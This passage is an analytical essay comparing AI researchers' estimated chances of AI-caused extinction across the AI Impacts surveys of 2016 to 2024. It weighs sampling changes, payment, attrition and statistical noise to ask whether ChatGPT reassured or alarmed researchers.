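A few other 2022 answers differ from those before and after. The predicted date for full automation of labour was later in 2022 than in any other year. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it, and 67% chose the second half in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. These questions are not directly about extinction, but the answers are a slight sign that the 2022 group may have been somewhat unusual.

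The answers on safety research suggest the opposite. Support for prioritising it more rose by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022. Nearly all of the rise was in the share who chose "much more", which went from 14% to 33%, while the share who chose "more" was 35% in both years. If the rise had been a fluke of the 2022 sample, it should have disappeared in 2023, but it did not. Researchers probably did become more concerned between 2016 and 2022, and whatever was unusual about the 2022 group added to that.

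Payment is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because the $50 reward in 2023 was not new. In March 2023 AI Impacts wrote that it had usually offered money for completing the 2022 survey too, and that it offered $50 in the final round after some experimentation. The 2022 respondents were therefore not mostly unpaid volunteers with a special interest in the subject.

The 2016 answers could help show whether ChatGPT explains the change. If the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more was close to 38% in 2016, as in 2023, then 2022 was the unusual year and there is less change for ChatGPT to explain. If it was close to 48%, as in 2022, then 2023 was the unusual year. The published 2016 median of 5% is compatible with either share. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues found a median of only 2%, but it doesn't help either, because its question was similar but not identical.

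### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio covered the results more fully than SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, which gives the same median and a mean that matches after rounding. Because both outlets reported the same survey, their agreement helps rule out copying errors but does not independently confirm the results.

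The sample changed again. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people it believed had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. It received 2,052 replies, 10% of all addresses, compared with 14% in the previous survey. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of those who replied, which left 1,580. Portfolio does not report whether AI Impacts applied the same filter to the 2023 answers. If it did not, and if the same proportion of the 2023 respondents had been invited by mistake and those people were ten points less likely to answer 10% or more, the filter alone would have raised the 2024 share by about two points.

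Attrition is less of a problem. Of the 1,580 people analysed, 1,489 (94%) answered one of the three direct questions, almost the same share as in 2023. AI Impacts also warns that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it recruits from. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. SMARTmania describes video interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. But the interviewers at Palisade Research, the non-profit that published the interviews, recruited people through their own contacts and acknowledge that the group isn't representative.

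The doubling of the median on the general extinction question requires very few people to change their answers. In 2023, 1,321 people answered this question, so the median was the 661st answer in order of size. About 621 people (47%) had said 10% or more. If 40 of those who said 5% had said 10% instead, the median would have been 10%. Those 40 people are 3% of the group, and their change would have raised the mean by only 0.15 percentage points.

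The mean rose by about two points, which is modest, but a median could double with a much smaller rise. Portfolio does not give the number of people who answered the general question alone. If it was about half of the 1,489, the rise is about two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

Pooling the three versions of the question gives a firmer comparison. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any version gave at least a 10% chance, and that the mean answer was 18.2%. Pooling the 2023 answers the same way gives about 46.5% and a mean of 16.6%. The share therefore rose by four or five points, nearly three standard errors. This assumes that the three versions were the same in both years. Dividing the 2023 respondents equally among the versions would have given almost the same pooled figures.

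Portfolio also reports that 26% of the 2024 respondents gave a chance of 25% or more. About one in ten did so in 2023, but they were answering a different question, the one with five outcomes, so the share of very worried researchers may not have more than doubled in 14 months.

Other 2024 answers are mixed. Support for more safety research was 72%, two points higher than in 2023. AI Impacts also asked which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future" (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). In 2024, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who chose a much slower rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 9%. AI Impacts first asked this question in 2023, so there are no answers from before ChatGPT.

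Researchers' answers to the direct questions about extinction rose slightly over two years of using language models such as ChatGPT. If these well-behaved models had given researchers lasting reassurance, the answers should have stayed level or fallen. Researchers could still have been briefly reassured in 2023 before later events reversed the effect, but their answers to the direct questions at the time showed no sign of this.

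Neither press report gives the 2024 result for the five-outcome question, the only result that can be compared directly with the earlier fall. If the share returned to about 48%, that would suggest the 2023 figure was temporary, and would count against both lasting reassurance and a permanent effect of the new venues. If it stayed near 38%, the result would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect a lasting change of opinion, an unusual 2022 sample, or a lasting effect of the added venues or of a new question order, if AI Impacts kept that order in 2024. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare the 2024 answers of NeurIPS and ICML authors alone with the same group's answers from 2022 and 2023.

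### Other surveys of researchers

No other survey appears to have asked AI researchers the same extinction question both before and after November 2022. Grace and colleagues list eight earlier expert surveys besides their own from 2016, including the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, all from before ChatGPT. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question, but a study done once can't show a change. It also measured researchers' main concerns, not the probability they assign to extinction, and a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes.

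*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a small before-and-after survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the general extinction question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The paper's likely reasons for the gap include a self-selected audience, an extra word in the question ("unimpeded"), answers in ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. With so many differences at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. Comparing 2022 with 2023 has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the venues, parts of the questionnaire and the state of AI all changed between the two surveys.

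It would have helped if the 2023 survey had asked respondents whether their estimates had risen or fallen over the past year, and why. The answers would have been imperfect, because people misremember what they used to think. But if many respondents had mentioned ChatGPT or language models, that would have been the first direct evidence for the reassurance hypothesis, and if hardly any had, that would have been strong evidence against it.
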